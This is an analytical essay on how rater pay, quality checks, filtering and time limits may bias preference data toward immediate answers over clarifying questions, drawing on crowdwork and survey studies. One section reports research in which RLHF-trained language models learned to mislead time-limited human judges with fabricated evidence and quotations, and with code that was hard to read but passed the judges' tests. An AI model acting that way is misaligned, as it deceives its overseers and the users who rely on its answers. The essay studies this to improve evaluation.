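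Some simulated users work like an answer key. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), the user has a prepared reply to one expected question and responds "irrelevant" to anything else. This tests whether the model asks the right question, but not whether anyone would want to be asked. The paper also argues that answering well after the clarification is still the harder part. If so, the 95 per cent success rate in the worked example is optimistic. At 70 per cent, with the same penalty for the extra turn, asking would only match answering immediately.

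Developers can make their simulated users less obliging. According to *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), making simulated users slightly more impatient or less cooperative can change success rates greatly. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) gives each simulated user limited patience, and when it runs out, the assistant has to work with what it has learned. In its study with real people, the assistant can ask up to 15 questions and the participant decides when to stop. How much patience to simulate depends on how real users react to questions.

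Human labels avoid this problem but cost more. Wu and colleagues paid $10 per conversation, which took 28 minutes on average, while Lambert estimates that a single comparison costs at least $1. For $1,000, a developer could get 100 conversations or 1,000 single-turn labels. If each gave one preference, chance would move the overall result by about 5 points with the conversations and 1.6 with the single-turn labels. On that budget, the conversations would give the better estimate only if the single-turn labels were biased by more than about 5 points. With $100,000, that threshold falls to about half a point, so the extra cost matters less to a large company than to a university group. A double-turn label would also cost much less than a half-hour conversation, because it adds only one exchange to a single-turn label.

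A rating of a whole conversation is also harder to interpret. If a chatbot asks a good question in its second message and makes a mistake in its eighth, a single score at the end reflects both. Smith and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people give extra weight to the beginning and end of what they judge, so a useful question in the middle may get little credit. Showing raters more of the conversation does not always make them more consistent. In *Context Does Matter* (2024), crowdworkers agreed more about whether a reply was relevant when they could see the whole preceding dialogue, but they agreed well about its usefulness when they saw only part of it.

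Labels given after the exchange may even favour questions too much. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had 180 people make everyday decisions with an assistant, such as choosing a smart lock that could be installed within a week. Half answered two clarifying questions first. Some of the assistant's recommendations broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing installation in two weeks.

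People who had answered questions were more satisfied than people who had not been asked any, and they spent less time reading the recommendation, an average of 55 seconds against 81. They also accepted more of the flawed recommendations unchanged, 52 per cent against 39 per cent. Their acceptance rate was 60 per cent when the flaw was in a part of the decision that the questions had covered and 43 per cent when it was elsewhere.

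This may be partly reasonable, because the assistant used people's answers to fit the rest of the recommendation to their tastes, so a flawed one could still suit them better overall. When Zheng and colleagues looked only at the flawed paragraphs, the difference between the two groups was smaller and could have been due to chance. Still, a rater who has just answered a question may feel understood and check the result less carefully. Double-turn labels based on a rater's impression would then rate some questions too highly. Zhang, Knox and Choi's labels avoid this because a program compares the final answer with a known one, but this works only for requests whose correct answer someone has already written down.

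## Does pay by the item, with its quality checks, favour quick answers?

Raters paid by the item earn nothing extra for the time they spend thinking about where a conversation would lead. Experiments on crowdwork show that piece rates can make people work faster and less accurately. But those experiments used tasks such as finding typos, where workers didn't have to choose between a reply that asks a question and one that gives an answer. There is little evidence that working faster makes raters favour immediate answers.

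### What care costs the rater

If an item pays $1, a rater who skims both replies in two minutes earns $30 an hour, and one who takes six minutes to check them earns $10. If the rater's time is worth $15 an hour, the four extra minutes cost $1, as much as the item pays.

A developer can try to make skimming costly with gold questions. Say one item in 20 is a gold question, and care raises the chance of passing it from 60 to 90 per cent. Taking care over an item then lowers the chance of failing a check by 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5 percentage points. For that to be worth $1, each failure must cost the rater

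$1 / 0.015 ≈ $67

A developer is unlikely to fine a rater $67 over a $1 item, though losing the job could easily cost the rater that much. Even with a penalty that large, a careful rater spends $1.50 worth of time on each $1 item and still fails one gold question in ten. After expected penalties, the rater would lose about 83 cents an item whether working carefully or skimming, so a sensible rater would quit. To get careful work, the developer would also have to raise the pay to about $1.83 an item.

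The penalty needed depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls from $67 to $17 if one item in five is a gold question, but rises to $400 if the gold questions are so easy that care raises the pass rate by only 5 points. Easy gold questions catch people who click at random, but they give a skimmer hardly any reason to slow down. If the rater could always spend the four minutes skimming two more items, those minutes are worth $2 and the $67 penalty becomes $133.

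Raters paid by the hour, unlike those paid by the item, lose no money by taking care. At $15 an hour, a rater earns $1.50 for six minutes of checking. But the buyer pays three times as much for a careful label as for a quick one, and has to find another way to stop raters idling.

Piece rates work best where a buyer can easily spot bad work. *Volunteering Versus Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) reports in its literature review that the Safelite Glass Corporation became 44 per cent more productive when it switched its windscreen installers from hourly wages to piece rates. The company also had a policy that discouraged shoddy work. A badly fitted windscreen leaks, and the customer complains. A thoughtless label looks like any other label, so a buyer who pays by the label is paying only for quantity, which is the one part of the job that is easy to measure.

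### Experiments on tasks with known answers

Mao and colleagues ran the most useful comparison of piece rates with payment by time. They borrowed a task from Planet Hunters, a project in which volunteers look for planets around distant stars. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, looked at graphs of a star's brightness and marked any dips that a passing planet might have caused. The researchers added artificial dips to some graphs so they could check the marks. They randomly assigned 356 workers to be paid by the graph, by the minute or by the mark, at rates that came to roughly $5 an hour in each group.

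| Payment | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Marks that were correct | Dips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the graph | 21 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| By the minute | 35 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| By the mark | 28 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| None (volunteers) | about 50 | 1.25 | 65.6% | 51.8% |

The volunteers' time isn't strictly comparable because they used a slightly different screen with extra questions. Among the paid workers, those on a time rate spent over 60 per cent longer on each graph than those on a piece rate. They were idle for 15 per cent of that time, against 10 per cent for piece-rate workers, but their work was better. On the hardest graphs, workers paid by the graph missed far more dips than the volunteers or the workers paid by the mark.

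For preference data, the direction of the errors matters more than their number. Workers paid by the graph made about as many marks as workers paid by the minute, but got more of them wrong and missed more real dips. They were less accurate without leaning towards marking more or fewer dips. Payment by the mark, however, led workers to mark 40 per cent more dips than those paid by the minute, and a smaller share of their marks was correct. Mao and colleagues had suggested beforehand that this might happen without conscious cheating, since a worker who earns money for each planet may "see" more planets.

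The clearest bias appeared where raters earned more for one judgement than for another. This kind of bias is less likely when raters compare two finished replies, because they earn the same whichever they pick.

Collecting preferences during a live chat is different because the rater's choice affects how much work comes next. If raters are paid by the conversation, choosing a clarifying question makes each one take longer. Under payment by the turn, a question may save them effort, since a reply such as "Britain" is easier to type than a new request. A double-turn label always requires an extra exchange, and raters have a reason to dislike questions if the developer forgets to pay for it.

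In a 2009 experiment by Mason and Watts, raising the piece rate got Mechanical Turk workers to do more tasks but not to do them better. The tasks included putting images in order and finding words in a jumble of letters. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues explain in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) that Mason and Watts suspected an anchoring effect, in which workers judge what is fair by whatever the job offers, so a higher offer doesn't feel generous. Workers did put in more effort when Mason and Watts paid them for a completed bundle of tasks instead of for each one.

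In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) found that higher pay can improve the work. They offered 1,000 workers 50 cents each to proofread an article with 20 planted typos. Some workers learned after accepting the job that they would get an extra dollar regardless of how well they did. Others would get the dollar only if they found at least 75 per cent of the typos that other workers had found. Each group found 1.3 more typos on average than workers offered no bonus. The conditional bonus cost less because not everyone earned it.

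Ho and colleagues also told some workers that finding a single typo would guarantee their payment. Among workers offered no bonus, those given this guarantee found 1.5 fewer typos than those without it. A buyer on Mechanical Turk can refuse to pay for poor work, which also lowers the worker's approval rating, so people seem to treat even a flat payment as depending on quality. If raters imagine more checks than there are, my $67 calculation would overstate the temptation to skim.

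Across four tasks, Ho and colleagues found that bonuses improved the work only where people who spent longer on it did better. Comparing replies is partly a task of this kind. If a user asks when the clocks go back, a rater who looks it up will judge the reply "On the last Sunday in October" more accurately, but can't look up which country the user lives in. Better pay could therefore improve raters' judgements of facts without much changing their judgements of clarifying questions.

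Two other experiments bear on the question less directly. In *Pay It Backward*, Ikeda and Bernstein sent short surveys about phone reception to 300 people in Japan over twenty days in 2015. Paying 500 yen for every ten surveys, instead of 50 yen for each one, raised the completion rate from 49 to 57 per cent. It made no significant difference to how long people took or how accurately they described where they were, as checked against the phone's location. This is not very surprising, since both groups were still doing piecework at the same rate of pay.

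Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, varied both pay and instructions. They paid 307 participants £4.50 to label images and offered some another £3 for accuracy. The bonus raised accuracy by 3 per cent, while replacing a vague standard with clear rules raised it by 14 per cent. The group with both the bonus and clear rules was the most accurate, with about 87 per cent of its labels right. It was also the slowest, at 3.4 seconds an image, about a third longer than the fastest group. If preference data work the same way, a rule like LAION's on when to ask might do more than a bonus to help raters recognise a good question.

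*Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments* warns that the studies in which pay improved performance all had an objective way to check the work. Planted typos and artificial planets make such a check possible, but most preference comparisons have no equivalent. None of these experiments recorded whether people chose an immediate answer over a question, a hedge or a deferral.

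### Three ways to hurry

A rater in a hurry could choose at random, or choose the reply that looks more complete or the one that is quicker to read. These habits have very different effects. Suppose careful raters would prefer the clarifying question in 60 of 100 cases, and a third of raters are in a hurry.

| What hurried raters choose | Cases in which the question wins | What else the labels would contain |
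|---|---|---|
| Either reply, at random | 57 in 100 | Weaker preferences of every kind, including for correct answers |
| The reply that looks complete | 40 in 100 | More wins for long, confident replies, and more missed errors |
| The reply that is quicker to read | 73 in 100 | More wins for short replies, including deferrals |

If hurried raters choose at random, they weaken the majority without reversing it, like the accidental errors in the opening section. If they instead choose whichever reply looks complete, they reverse the majority once they make up more than one in six raters. If half of them choose the complete reply and half the short one, their choices cancel out, and the result is the same as if they had chosen at random.

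There is a reasonable case that hurried raters judge replies by how complete they are. Survey researchers call it satisficing when someone settles for a good-enough answer instead of working out the best one. A satisficing rater picks a reply as soon as they find an acceptable reason to. In the clocks example, "this one answers the question" is an acceptable reason that takes a second to find. To prefer "Which country are you in?", the rater has to notice that the other reply assumes a country. NVIDIA's raters also had to justify each choice in writing, and "this one answers the question" is the easier reason to write down.

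A satisficing rater might instead pick the first acceptable reply on the screen. If the developer shuffles the order, this wouldn't favour answers over questions, because each would come first equally often.

The preference data fit only loosely with the idea that raters judge replies by completeness. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most of the errors in assertive replies. Non-experts paid to label MultiPref preferred longer replies more than twice as strongly as unpaid visitors to Chatbot Arena did, by Findeis and colleagues' measure. But the two datasets contain different replies, and people may like long replies for good reasons. Such a strong preference for length is also some evidence against the idea that many raters picked whichever reply was quickest to read.

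Some raters may have no preference to record, even when they aren't hurried. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers have spent years refining how they use preference labels without checking that the labels reflect actual preferences. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. People also make up preferences on the spot from whatever stands out. In PRISM, one rater saw an exchange in which a user typed "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. The rater saw this same exchange three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

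The rater who compares replies about the clocks is in a similar position. They didn't ask the question and don't need the answer, so it doesn't matter to them which country it applies to. If they make up a preference on the spot, a date on the screen probably stands out more than a country nobody has mentioned. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test this, but labels could lean toward immediate answers in this way without any rater being lazy.

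There is some evidence that unstable labels can lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, the half of raters who treated similar prompts less consistently gave ratings about 13 points lower than the other half. If inconsistency were only noise, the two halves should have had about the same average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts.

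Part of that gap could come from the scale. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so high ratings and consistency would go together even if nobody was careless. We also can't tell from a lean toward calling prompts harmless whether unstable raters favour answers over questions.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks. This counts against an explanation based on pay, because if attentive raters still give unstable labels, slower and better-paid raters may too.

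### When a check rewards the expected choice

Checkers usually have to compare preference labels with another opinion, which may be the developer's, a reward model's or that of the other raters, rather than with clear errors such as typos. This gives raters who want to pass a reason to choose the answer they think the checker expects.

An early experiment shows how strong this incentive can be. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen compared fourteen ways of motivating workers on Mechanical Turk. Workers did best when their pay depended on anticipating what other workers would answer. According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), the control group averaged 2.08 correct answers, and the two best schemes, one of which punished workers for disagreeing with the others, added almost half an answer. Ho and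 colleagues note that the bonuses were tiny, 3 cents on top of 30, which may be why most of the other schemes did so little.

When questions have right answers, other people's answers are a decent guide to them, so rewarding agreement improves accuracy. When raters are asked for preferences, rewarding agreement may only encourage conformity. Suppose a rater prefers the clarifying question but expects 70 per cent of the others to choose the immediate answer. If matching another rater earns 50 cents, the rater can expect to earn 35 cents on average by choosing the answer and 15 by choosing the question. This can bias the data toward immediate answers even when nobody is in a hurry, as long as raters believe, rightly or wrongly, that most others would choose them.

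Gold questions can have the same effect, depending on who chooses them. Preference comparisons usually have no clearly correct label, so Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, look for pairs that come close to having one by picking those on which a reward model is most certain. In most of the six datasets they tested, the most certain tenth of a Skywork reward model's choices matched the human labels more than 90 per cent of the time.

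They then tested such gold questions on 90 raters, alongside a cruder check that tells the rater which option to select. On the rest of the work, raters who got all the gold questions right agreed with the dataset's existing labels more often than raters who got any wrong. The gap was smaller with the cruder check. So the gold questions were good at finding raters who judge as others do. Such raters are usually careful, but the questions would also exclude a careful rater with unusual preferences.

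A reward model's biases could also get into the gold questions. Fein and colleagues found that other Skywork models often scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged correct one. If the model confidently misranks such a pair, the pair may become a gold question, and a rater who picks the correct answer will fail it. Liu and colleagues suggest having human experts review the model's selection, which should catch the obvious cases.

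Gold questions chosen this way are less likely to penalise raters for preferring clarifying questions. Raters often disagree about clarifying questions, and a reward model trained on their divided labels should have low confidence about them too, so most pairs containing one would never become gold questions. Those that did would probably be pairs in which the clarifying question was plainly bad.

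The bigger weakness is that gold questions may not catch a rater who always goes for the complete reply. In Liu and colleagues' mathematical model, a careless rater is a noisy one. In one version, the rater pays attention to a share θ of the items and flips a coin on the rest. If attentive raters would choose a reply with probability p, this rater chooses it with probability

θp + (1 − θ)/2

This is the random choice in the table above, and gold questions detect it well. But if the fuller reply is correct in every gold question, a rater who always picks the fuller reply without reading either one will get a perfect score, and the developer would conclude that this rater was fully attentive.

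Adding more gold questions doesn't solve this, and it helps less than one might expect even with ordinary carelessness. Liu and colleagues prove that when raters adjust their effort to the test, the uncertainty about who passes shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for n gold questions. Going from 100 to 400 gold questions reduces it by only a little more than half, because a longer test measures effort more precisely, which lets raters work just hard enough to pass.

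Some gold questions give workers both feedback and a score. Hettiachchi and colleagues paid workers to draw boxes around every face in an image, and accuracy fell as the number of faces rose. They tried paying more for images with more faces, paying bonuses afterwards and dividing up the work. Of the first five methods they tried, only visible gold, which tells workers as they go how well they are doing, improved quality. An improved version made the boxes 7.5 per cent more accurate than in the original task.

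Feedback works by teaching people what the buyer wants, which for faces is the correct answer. When raters judge replies, they learn the buyer's taste, or whatever pattern happens to run through the examples. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite earlier research in which the choice of training examples biased workers and an even mix of correct labels gave the best results. If an immediate answer wins in every example, raters will reasonably conclude that replies that ask a question are supposed to lose.

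### Choosing raters and discarding labels

Developers also use agreement to decide whom to hire. OpenAI tested candidates for InstructGPT partly by comparing their rankings of replies with its researchers' rankings, and looked for about 75 per cent agreement. Whether this favours immediate answers depends on the researchers' own preferences. OpenAI approved of some clarifying questions in its guide, so the test could just as well have favoured people who recognise good ones.

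NVIDIA filtered the labels more heavily. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had three raters score each reply for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and added two more raters if the scores were more than two points apart. As with HelpSteer3, they kept the three scores that agreed most. The vendor removed the work of raters it didn't trust and raters who often disagreed with others. The researchers then dropped about 10 per cent of samples because the raters' scores still differed by more than two points. In all, about half of the individual annotations were left out of the published dataset.

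Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 at the start to 0.79 at the end, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of the rise came from clearer guidelines and some from removing disagreement from the data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that raters can differ because of personal preference as well as misunderstanding, and say they chose the two-point limit as a compromise.

Suppose three raters score a clarifying question 1 and two score it 4, for an average of 2.2. A filter that keeps only the three raters who agree most lowers the average to 1. If three raters had scored it 4 and two had scored it 1, the filter would have raised the average from 2.8 to 4. The filter does not inherently favour answers over questions, but it turns a narrow majority into a unanimous one. If haste or habit produced that majority, the filter increases the bias and removes the evidence that anyone disagreed.

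Excluding raters who often disagree with others probably matters less. If a clarifying question appears in one in 20 pairs, a rater who always prefers it will disagree with the others on at most 5 per cent of pairs because of this preference. A vendor looking for consistent disagreement would be unlikely to notice.

The discarded 10 per cent of samples probably matter more, because they are likely to include many of the ambiguous requests where a clarifying question helps most.

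### Hourly pay and quotas

How much this matters for current chatbots depends on how their raters are paid, and the available facts don't show that. The 19 InstructGPT raters who answered a survey generally thought OpenAI paid them fairly, but this doesn't show whether they were paid by the item or by the hour.

Mercor's *Incentive Structures*, a guide for companies that buy data, recommends hourly pay, at least to begin with, and says that many of the top AI labs Mercor works with have adopted hourly pay. Mercor argues that pay by the task leads people to rush through the instructions, do the minimum that keeps them out of trouble, and look for easy tasks while skipping hard ones, so the finished data contain too few hard ones. Rates can vary with difficulty, but they need constant adjustment because the instructions keep changing.

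This is a sales document, and Mercor has a financial interest in the advice because it takes a percentage of what raters earn and so makes more money when a job takes more hours. Still, the document's description of rushing agrees with what Mao and colleagues measured. Its point about easy tasks suggests that piece rates could also keep ambiguous requests out of the data, as some written guides do.

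Hourly pay doesn't necessarily remove the pressure to work quickly. Mercor suggests that buyers monitor how long each person takes, add bonuses for each task, or cap the paid time per task, which comes close to a time limit. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that vendors who charge by the hour may run like call centres, with productivity quotas. A quota of 30 comparisons an hour would leave two minutes for each, the same time the skimming rater spent on a $1 item.

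## What do time limits do to raters' judgements?

Some raters have had as little as three minutes to audit a chatbot's answer. Alba's Bloomberg report, *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (2023), describes documents that set this deadline for work on Bard, which Google later renamed Gemini.

The effect of such limits on preference data is less clear. Nobody seems to have asked raters to choose between the same answers and clarifying questions under different time limits. The nearest experiments are about spotting wrong answers and judging whether news articles match a search.

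### Limits on the job

FES, a German political foundation, calls average handling time one of the most widely used metrics in data work. In the survey of 160 American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69 per cent had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of them thought this was often too little time to do the task accurately. The survey circulated on social media and through worker networks in 2025, so workers with grievances may have been more likely to respond.

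| Time | Task | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| As little as 3 minutes | Auditing an answer from Bard | Documents described by Alba |
| 5 minutes | Checking facts on a Google project | One worker, interviewed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| 5 minutes on average | Reading and grading an essay-length text, then writing feedback, for the platform Outlier | One former worker, same interviews |
| Several hours (time taken, not a limit) | Writing a question, an ideal answer and a list of criteria for Mercor | One worker, in the 2026 feature from 凤凰网 |

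Ed Stackhouse, a rater employed by the contractor Appen, told Alba that an automated system flagged raters who took too long, but Google denied this in 2023. Alba doesn't report Google denying the three-minute deadlines. Google also said that its suppliers decide raters' hours and tasks, and that the ratings "don't directly impact" what its models write. The ratings could still affect the models indirectly, such as through a reward model.

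Even a rater with plenty of time might not have checked much. In its guidelines, Google told raters judging helpfulness to rely on what they knew or a quick web search, and said they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check". In one example, an answer about Michael Jackson gave the wrong year for a film, which the guidelines counted as a minor error. That is reasonable for a question about who Jackson was, but some missed errors in such data may come from the instructions rather than from time limits.

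A time target can also turn an hourly wage into something like a piece rate. A worker at the vendor Telus told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that if a five-minute video review took ten minutes, the company paid for five. At $14 an hour, a common wage there, the worker would get $1.17 for ten minutes of work, or $7 an hour. Another worker recalled a manager warning raters to get their times down or lose the project. The Nation (2025) reports that GlobalLogic, which employs about 1,400 raters under a contract with Google, laid off hundreds of workers in early 2025, so raters had reason to take such warnings seriously.

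Some raters respond by avoiding slow tasks. More than 60 per cent of those surveyed had at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on because the time was too short, and 33 per cent did so frequently every week. This keeps some guesses out of the data, but it may also remove the requests that are hardest to check, for which a deferral is often the best reply. Google had encouraged raters to pass on material that needed expertise they lacked. In late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google began telling them to rate the parts they understood.

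The Mercor worker spent several hours on each task, which suggests that a five-minute limit is not typical of expert work in 2026. But her first project involved writing training material, not choosing between two replies.

### Three minutes with a persuasive answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often raters with a time limit accept wrong answers. They hired 35 experienced readers through the freelance site Upwork. Each reader had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. The reader also saw which answer a model had chosen and its argument for that choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which takes about a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary pace. So the readers could search the passage for evidence but not read it through.

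In a second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could write and run their own tests.

The researchers collected these judgements for models before and after reinforcement learning with three sources of reward. The table covers only items that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
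|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, 3 minutes | Earlier human judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, 3 minutes | Votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, 10 minutes | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training mainly made the models better at seeming right and hardly improved their accuracy. In the first row's experiment, the readers' overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, which is worse than random guessing.

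The raters were making an effort. They used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. But the trained model invented more convincing evidence and kept its argument consistent, while the untrained one sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. One rater accepted a wrong answer because of the statistics in a made-up quotation. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' tests.

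Suppose a rater prefers "I don't know" to a wrong answer whenever they spot the mistake, and prefers the answer otherwise. At the rates in the first row, the rater would prefer the deferral to 59 in 100 of the untrained model's wrong answers, but to only 35 in 100 of the trained model's. If the developer then collected new labels from the same raters, they would favor deferring even less. This is a projection from Wen and colleagues' figures, since they did not offer raters a deferral, but it shows how persuasive answers could increase the bias toward answering from one round of training to the next.

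We can't tell from the experiment how much of this is due to the time limit. Raters had the same limit before and after training, so it may explain part of the high starting rates, but it can't explain the rise by itself.

The training data are also evidence against haste as the cause of the rise. The first reward was based on judgements by people who had no time limit. Training on their judgements increased the acceptance of wrong answers by 24.1 points, and training on the Chatbot Arena votes increased it by 23.5. A model can evidently learn to persuade hurried raters from labels made without a time limit. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for being correct, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

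The pay scheme for the programming task discouraged raters from admitting doubt. A rater who reported full confidence earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, while one who chose "unsure" earned $2. Someone with no idea would therefore earn $5 on average by guessing and reporting full confidence. Wen and colleagues did this on purpose, and warn against treating the ratings as real probabilities. Since the scheme stayed the same throughout, it doesn't explain the rise either, though it probably added some guesses to both sets of judgements.

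### A task where a limit helped

Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), however, found in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* that limiting raters' time improved the quality of their judgements. They asked crowdworkers in the United States and India to rate how relevant news articles were to a search topic on a four-step scale, and compared the ratings with those of trained assessors. The best results came with 25 to 30 seconds per article.

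The detailed figures in Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, suggest a different reading. The thesis measures agreement with the trained assessors on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Time with the article | American workers | Indian workers |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Up to 15 seconds | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Up to 30 seconds | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Exactly 30 seconds | 0.61 | 0.50 |

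A time limit made almost no difference when workers could move on early. The one clear gain was among Americans who had to keep the article on the screen for the full 30 seconds. Without a limit, the median worker took 13 seconds and three-quarters finished within about 27, so "exactly 30 seconds" made most people look for longer than they would have chosen. The result supports a minimum time at least as much as a maximum.

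A maximum time limit may still help by cutting off people who have left the task. In the experiment without a limit, workers who took between 5 and 25 seconds agreed most with the assessors, and those who took longest agreed less. But slow workers may have had harder articles or less skill, and this comparison can't separate those explanations. The scores also come from only five search topics and vary a good deal. For example, American workers scored 0.54 with exactly 25 seconds and 0.61 with exactly 30.

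Very short limits mostly made judgements worse, though extra workers could make up for some of the loss. In one test the article disappeared after 3, 7, 15 or 30 seconds, and Maddalena judges 3 and 7 seconds too short in most cases. In another, each article was viewed for 150 seconds in total, divided among a few workers or many. Twenty-five Americans who each saw an article for 6 seconds reached a combined score of 0.54, slightly better than five with no limit. Twenty-five workers in India with the same 6 seconds scored only 0.38. The American result is consistent with hasty mistakes being mostly random and cancelling out. A persuasive reply would mislead many raters in the same way, so extra workers would help much less.

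Judging relevance is also much easier than checking a chatbot's reply. A reader can often tell from a few paragraphs whether an article is about the search topic, and factual errors don't affect that judgement. Training shapes a chatbot's replies to score well with raters, whereas journalists didn't write these articles to win the workers' approval. Agreement was lower on the two most technical topics, ultraviolet damage to the eyes and carbon monoxide poisoning, and Maddalena suggests that time limits may suit general topics better. Thirty seconds was generous for most of these articles, while Wen and colleagues' three minutes was perhaps a fifth of the time needed to read the passage.

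### Labels later in a session

Raters' judgements can also change during a session. Maddalena reports that the first two judgements in a session of eight were typically worse than the rest, because workers were still learning the task. The American scores fit this, averaging about 0.39 for the first two articles and 0.54 for the other six. The Indian scores averaged about 0.47 in both parts, so the effect may not be general.

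In *Improving Annotation Quality*, a doctoral thesis from Munich, Beck (2025) found that annotators in a hate speech task became slightly less likely to label statements hateful or offensive as they went on. They may have been tired, or their standards may have shifted after they read many unpleasant statements. Either would bias the labels in one direction rather than just make them noisier.

The same could happen with clarifying questions. A tired rater might stop considering what the user meant and choose whichever reply looks finished, or might grow more tolerant of questions after noticing how many requests are vague. If the share of raters choosing the question fell steadily from 50 per cent on the first item to 40 per cent on the last, the average would be 45 per cent. That would give the other reply a small majority, which training can magnify. Shuffling the items would spread the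 drift evenly across requests but leave the average at 45 per cent. A company could look for this drift with the within-session check that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose.

Extra work can also affect labels, even without a time limit. Beck had annotators review labels that they believed an AI had produced. The annotators were less likely to correct an error if they also had to supply the right value. A rating form that requires an explanation for every factual error could have a similar effect, because reporting an error takes longer than accepting the answer. This is particularly likely when a rater has three minutes for the whole task.

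### Time to check and time to imagine

A short time limit could favour immediate answers in two ways. Raters have less time to check facts, so they are more likely to prefer a confident error to a hedged or deferred answer. They also have less time to imagine the user's next turn, so a useful clarifying question could look like an unfinished reply.

Most of the evidence is about whether raters catch errors. Wen and colleagues measured how often raters with limited time accept wrong answers, but they did not vary the limit. Mao and colleagues varied pay rather than the time allowed, and found that piece-rate workers were faster and less accurate than those paid by the minute. More time would therefore probably help raters catch some errors, at least where they can look up the facts.

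No study has tested, even indirectly, whether time limits affect how well raters imagine the next turn. Eskenazi and colleagues found that raters often changed their scores when they saw the other person's next message, but didn't test whether more time would have helped raters predict that message.

Time limits may have a smaller effect here. Looking up when the clocks go back might take a minute, but realising that the user could be in Chicago takes only a few seconds, if it occurs to the rater at all. Even a three-minute limit allows for that, and five more minutes wouldn't necessarily help a rater who had already assumed the user was in Britain. Time probably matters more when the direct answer is long, because a rater may spend all three minutes reading it and never return to what the user left out. A rater who runs out of time might also choose the clarifying question because it contains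 little to check.

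## Would unpaid users choose the immediate answer anyway?

Raters may give clarifying questions and hedges lower scores simply because people dislike them. Someone who asks when the clocks go back wants a date, and "Which country are you in?" makes them type another message first. If raters share this dislike and report it honestly, paying them by the hour or giving them ten more minutes would not change the labels, and chatbots that answer immediately are giving people what they want.

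This argument holds only if users agree with raters when they first read the two replies and still do once they know how things turned out. The people who tried Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbots changed their minds, rating the overconfident version much lower once they learned what they had bought. If most users are like that, the labels are still biased toward immediate answers, but pay and deadlines didn't cause the bias.

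### A narrow wrong answer or a wide right one

People put up with some error to get an answer they can use. In three studies, *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) had participants rank estimates and found that they traded accuracy against informativeness. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes one of the questions, which compared two estimates of the number of United Nations members in 1987, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300. The researchers told respondents that the correct number was 159. Although only the wide estimate contained that number, 90 per cent thought the narrow one was better.

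They gave up less accuracy than it seems, because the middle of the narrow range is 14 too low and the middle of the wide one is 16 too high. Yaniv and Foster suggest that people judge an error relative to the precision the speaker claimed. Yaniv and Foster therefore divide the distance between the truth and the middle of the range by the width of the range, which gives an error of 1.4 for the narrow estimate and 0.06 for the wide one. Respondents accepted the larger relative error because the narrow estimate was more informative.

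This is good evidence of a real preference, since the respondents chose after learning the truth. The preference is also easy to understand. "Some time in autumn" is a correct answer to when the clocks go back in London, Chicago and Sydney, but it is too vague to be much use. However, nothing the respondents were doing depended on the number of UN members. Someone who had relied on an estimate of 150 to set out chairs for the delegates might have ranked the estimates differently.

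Yaniv and Foster also point out that listeners reward an informative estimate as soon as they hear it, but reward an accurate one only once the facts are known. *Perceived accuracy of prediction intervals* (2018) adds that a wide range may look like a better forecast in retrospect. A rater who judges a single reply labels it before the facts are known.

### Doubtful advice and doubtful advisors

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) seems at first to have found the opposite. In 11 studies, 4,806 people received advice about uncertain events, mostly that day's basketball and baseball games. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives examples: one advisor might say that the Chicago Cubs would win, and another that they had a 57 per cent chance. Some advisors also opened with "I am not sure".

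People thought less of advisors who said they weren't sure, but they rated percentages at least as highly as flat predictions. In one comparison, more than 80 per cent chose an advisor who gave approximate chances over one who made flat predictions, whichever advisor came second, according to results quoted in an economist's blog post, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022). "Will probably win" was the only form of uncertain advice that did badly.

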